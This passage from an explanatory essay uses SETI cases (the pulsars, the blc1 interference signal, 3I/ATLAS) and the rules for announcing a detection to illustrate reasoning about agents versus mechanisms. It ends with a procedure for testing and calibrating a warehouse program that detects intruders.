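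Penny (2013), in *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, points out that neither finding was conclusive. Aliens might have put their transmitter far from any star, and several sources could mean that aliens are common. But Penny thinks the astronomers were right to drop the alien explanation, because the only evidence for it was that the pulses were sharp and regular, and a neutron star (the collapsed core of a dead star) could explain both. Penny also concludes that some of the group took aliens seriously for about three weeks, but Bell Burnell disputes this and told him that the idea was always a joke.

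The astronomers' first list did not include the right device explanation, just as the gridworld experiments did not include a homing device. A learner can allow for this by reserving some probability for devices that nobody has thought of. Suppose that, before the pulses are seen, it gives aliens a one in a million chance and unknown devices a one in a thousand chance. Even if aliens would be 100 times as likely as an unknown device to produce the pulses, an unknown device is still ten times as likely as aliens to be the source.

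It is hard to say how much probability to reserve. *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround* (2026) explains that nobody generally knows how often something other than life produces an apparent sign of life, partly because the cause may be a mechanism that nobody anticipated. If f is the chance that life produces the sign on a given planet, and C is the chance that something else does, then

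P(sign) = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

If astronomers see a possible sign of life on 10% of planets, life may be producing it every time, or there may be no life anywhere and something else may be producing it. Looking at more planets will not tell them which is true. *Comparative biosignatures with systemic retrievals* (2025) therefore proposes first estimating an "abiotic baseline", a description of what planets look like without life, and then searching for planets that depart from it.

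### The best of four million signals

In 2019 the SETI project Breakthrough Listen used the Parkes radio telescope in Australia to observe Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, for 26 hours. Smith, Price and colleagues (2021), in *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, report that their software detected 4,172,702 narrow-band signals. Almost all such signals come from human equipment. To filter these out, the team regularly pointed the telescope away from the star, because a signal from there should then disappear. That left 5,160 candidates, and further checks left one, which the team called blc1.

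No known natural source produces such a narrow signal. Its frequency also drifted smoothly for hours, as it would if the transmitter were on a moving planet. In *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered vehicles, aircraft, satellites and space probes, but none fitted. They then searched the same recordings for similar signals at other frequencies and found 36 that drifted in the same way and 27 that were mirror images. All of them also appeared when the telescope was pointing away from the star, so they were interference.

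The gaps between blc1 and three of its lookalikes were multiples of about 2 MHz, which suggested that an electronic clock running at that rate was mixing with other interference. Nobody had meant to transmit at blc1's frequency. By coincidence, the signal had been too weak to notice whenever the telescope turned away. A few such coincidences are likely among millions of signals, and the filter was designed to keep signals that seemed to disappear when the telescope turned away. The astronomers had detected human technology, much as the people in the virtual forest had heard their own footsteps.

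Sheikh and colleagues turned the investigation into a checklist of ten steps. These include looking for weaker traces of the signal when the telescope points away from the target, searching old recordings from the same observatory for similar signals, and trying to detect the signal again with other instruments. Repeat observations of Proxima Centauri in 2020 and 2021 found nothing at blc1's frequency.

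### A visitor and its possible motives

In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third object known to have entered the Solar System from interstellar space. Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) soon analysed it as a possible alien craft, perhaps a hostile one, in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* They said they did not necessarily believe this, but wrote the paper because the consequences could be dire if it were true and because the idea was fun to pursue.

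High stakes are a good reason to spend a few hours checking an unlikely idea, but they don't make it more likely. Hibberd and colleagues offered weak evidence. They calculated that an object on this orbit had at most a 0.005% chance of passing as close as it did to Venus, Mars and Jupiter, but they did so after seeing the path, and nearly every path has some improbable feature. The coincidence favours aliens only if they were more likely to choose that path than a natural object was to follow it. Hibberd and colleagues also suggested that the object, which did not come close to Earth, might be avoiding notice. If the alien explanation fits both approaching a planet and avoiding one, neither is strong evidence for it.

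They did make a falsifiable prediction that a craft or weapon heading for Earth would arrive between 21 November and 5 December 2025, but none came. They had also counted the apparent absence of escaping gas as evidence, but later observations showed clear signs that the object was a comet.

For *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025), Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues listened to the object for 7.25 hours and detected 73,974,799 signals. Removing the most crowded frequencies left about 11 million, and removing signals whose drift didn't match the object's motion left about 2 million. Software that compared the object with a nearby patch of sky reduced these to 211, which people inspected and found were all human interference. Within the range they searched, the team could rule out a transmitter more powerful than 10 to 110 watts, roughly the power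 of a light bulb. They accepted that they would miss any transmitter in the 16% of the band they discarded as too crowded. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) finds no credible evidence that any of the three known interstellar objects is artificial.

### Checking, announcing and replying

Astronomers also have to tell the public how seriously to take a candidate, and a single score can conflate how likely a report is to be true with how much it would matter. The Rio Scale rates a reported detection from 1 to 10. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines the score as the product of the report's credibility and its consequences. This has the same form as p × M in the threshold rule, so it is a sensible way to decide what deserves attention. But a doubtful report of a spacecraft nearby could score the same as a solid report of a faint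 signal from across the galaxy, so the public can't use the score to judge whether a report is true. The newer Loeb Scale rates interstellar objects, from ordinary natural ones to confirmed artificial ones. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) defends using it to decide what to investigate before there is confirmation, but warns that its scores do not measure the probability of an artificial origin.

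SETI's reporting rules set a higher standard for announcing a detection than for investigating a candidate. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) traces these rules to a voluntary declaration of 1989, which the International Academy of Astronautics updated in 2010. The current version is the Academy's *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). Anyone may investigate a candidate on slight evidence. Before announcing a confirmed detection, the discoverers should ideally have more than one organisation check it with different instruments and methods. They should publish a peer-reviewed report with their data, and label speculation as speculation. If a candidate they have already made public turns out to be interference, they should promptly say so.

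Under the declaration, discoverers who have confirmed a detection should still not reply until international consultations have taken place through the United Nations and similar bodies. Martin Ryle, who led the Cambridge group in 1967, had worried that a reply might invite an invasion. Confirming that the aliens exist would not remove that worry, because their intentions would still be unknown.

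### A procedure for testing a learner

A designer can test an agent-detecting program in much the same way. Suppose a program watches a warehouse at night and judges whether a noise or movement comes from an agent, such as a burglar or a cat, or from something like a draught.

The company should start by finding the base rate for each part of the building, since people cause more of the noises in the loading bay than on the roof. The records must include uneventful nights, because guards report burglars and not draughts. They must also cover many noises. If agents cause one noise in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of the noises in a sample of 1,000 will come from an agent. Finding none in 3,000 would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the company can't decide between two estimates, it can average them, weighting each by how plausible it is.

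The program then needs good device explanations to compare with the agent ones, and both kinds must be able to draw on the same information. Suppose a heating pipe ticks as it cools, and the heating goes off when the guard goes home. A program without the heating timetable may infer that somebody is waiting for the guard to leave. The testers should include many such cases, and some devices the program's designers have never seen.

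Where they can, the testers should also change the consequences of a suspected agent's actions and watch whether it adapts, as Kenton and colleagues propose. They could move the valuable stock to another aisle on some nights and see whether the noises follow it. They should choose those nights by flipping a coin, because a regular schedule might happen to match a machine's rhythm, as the telescope's schedule happened to match blc1. If a noise is equally likely to come from either aisle on any night, wherever the stock is, the chance that it follows the stock for ten nights in a row is about 1 in 1,000.

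Next, the testers should check the program's probabilities. They collect all the cases to which it gave about a 20% chance of an agent, count how many really involved one, and do the same at other levels. Plotting the results gives a calibration curve. If the program's bias multiplies the odds of an agent by four, it will give a probability of 50% when the true figure is 20%, and 80% when the true figure is 50%. The testers can work out this factor from the curve and correct the bias by dividing the program's odds by it.

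A program that gave every noise the same probability of having been caused by an agent, equal to the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated but useless, so the testers should also plot hits against false alarms at every threshold and find the threshold where errors do the least harm overall, as in the table above. For both plots, they need the mix of cases that the program will encounter in use. If half of the test cases contain agents, a program that learns its prior from them will start with odds about 1,000 times too high for a warehouse where agents cause one noise in 1,000.

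A program that passes tests on natural cases may still be easy to fool. Testers should play recorded footsteps in an empty aisle, hang a coat on a pole, and have someone creep about in time with a flapping tarpaulin. They should report the error rates on these tests separately, since the ordinary false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how the program performs when somebody is trying to cause a false alarm. Some of the fakes should be rare and exploit mistakes the program has already made, because a real manipulator would do the same.

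Finally, the program needs separate probabilities and thresholds for whether something is an agent, what it wants, and whether it can feel. Suppose the program gives a shape behind some boxes a 90% chance of being an agent. If one agent in ten in that aisle is a thief, the chance that it has found a thief is only 9%, which may justify switching on a light but not calling the police. A forklift about to drive through the boxes should instead use the chance that the shape is something it could hurt, and stop even if that chance is very small. It shouldn't wait for signs of a goal, because a person asleep behind the boxes wouldn't show any.
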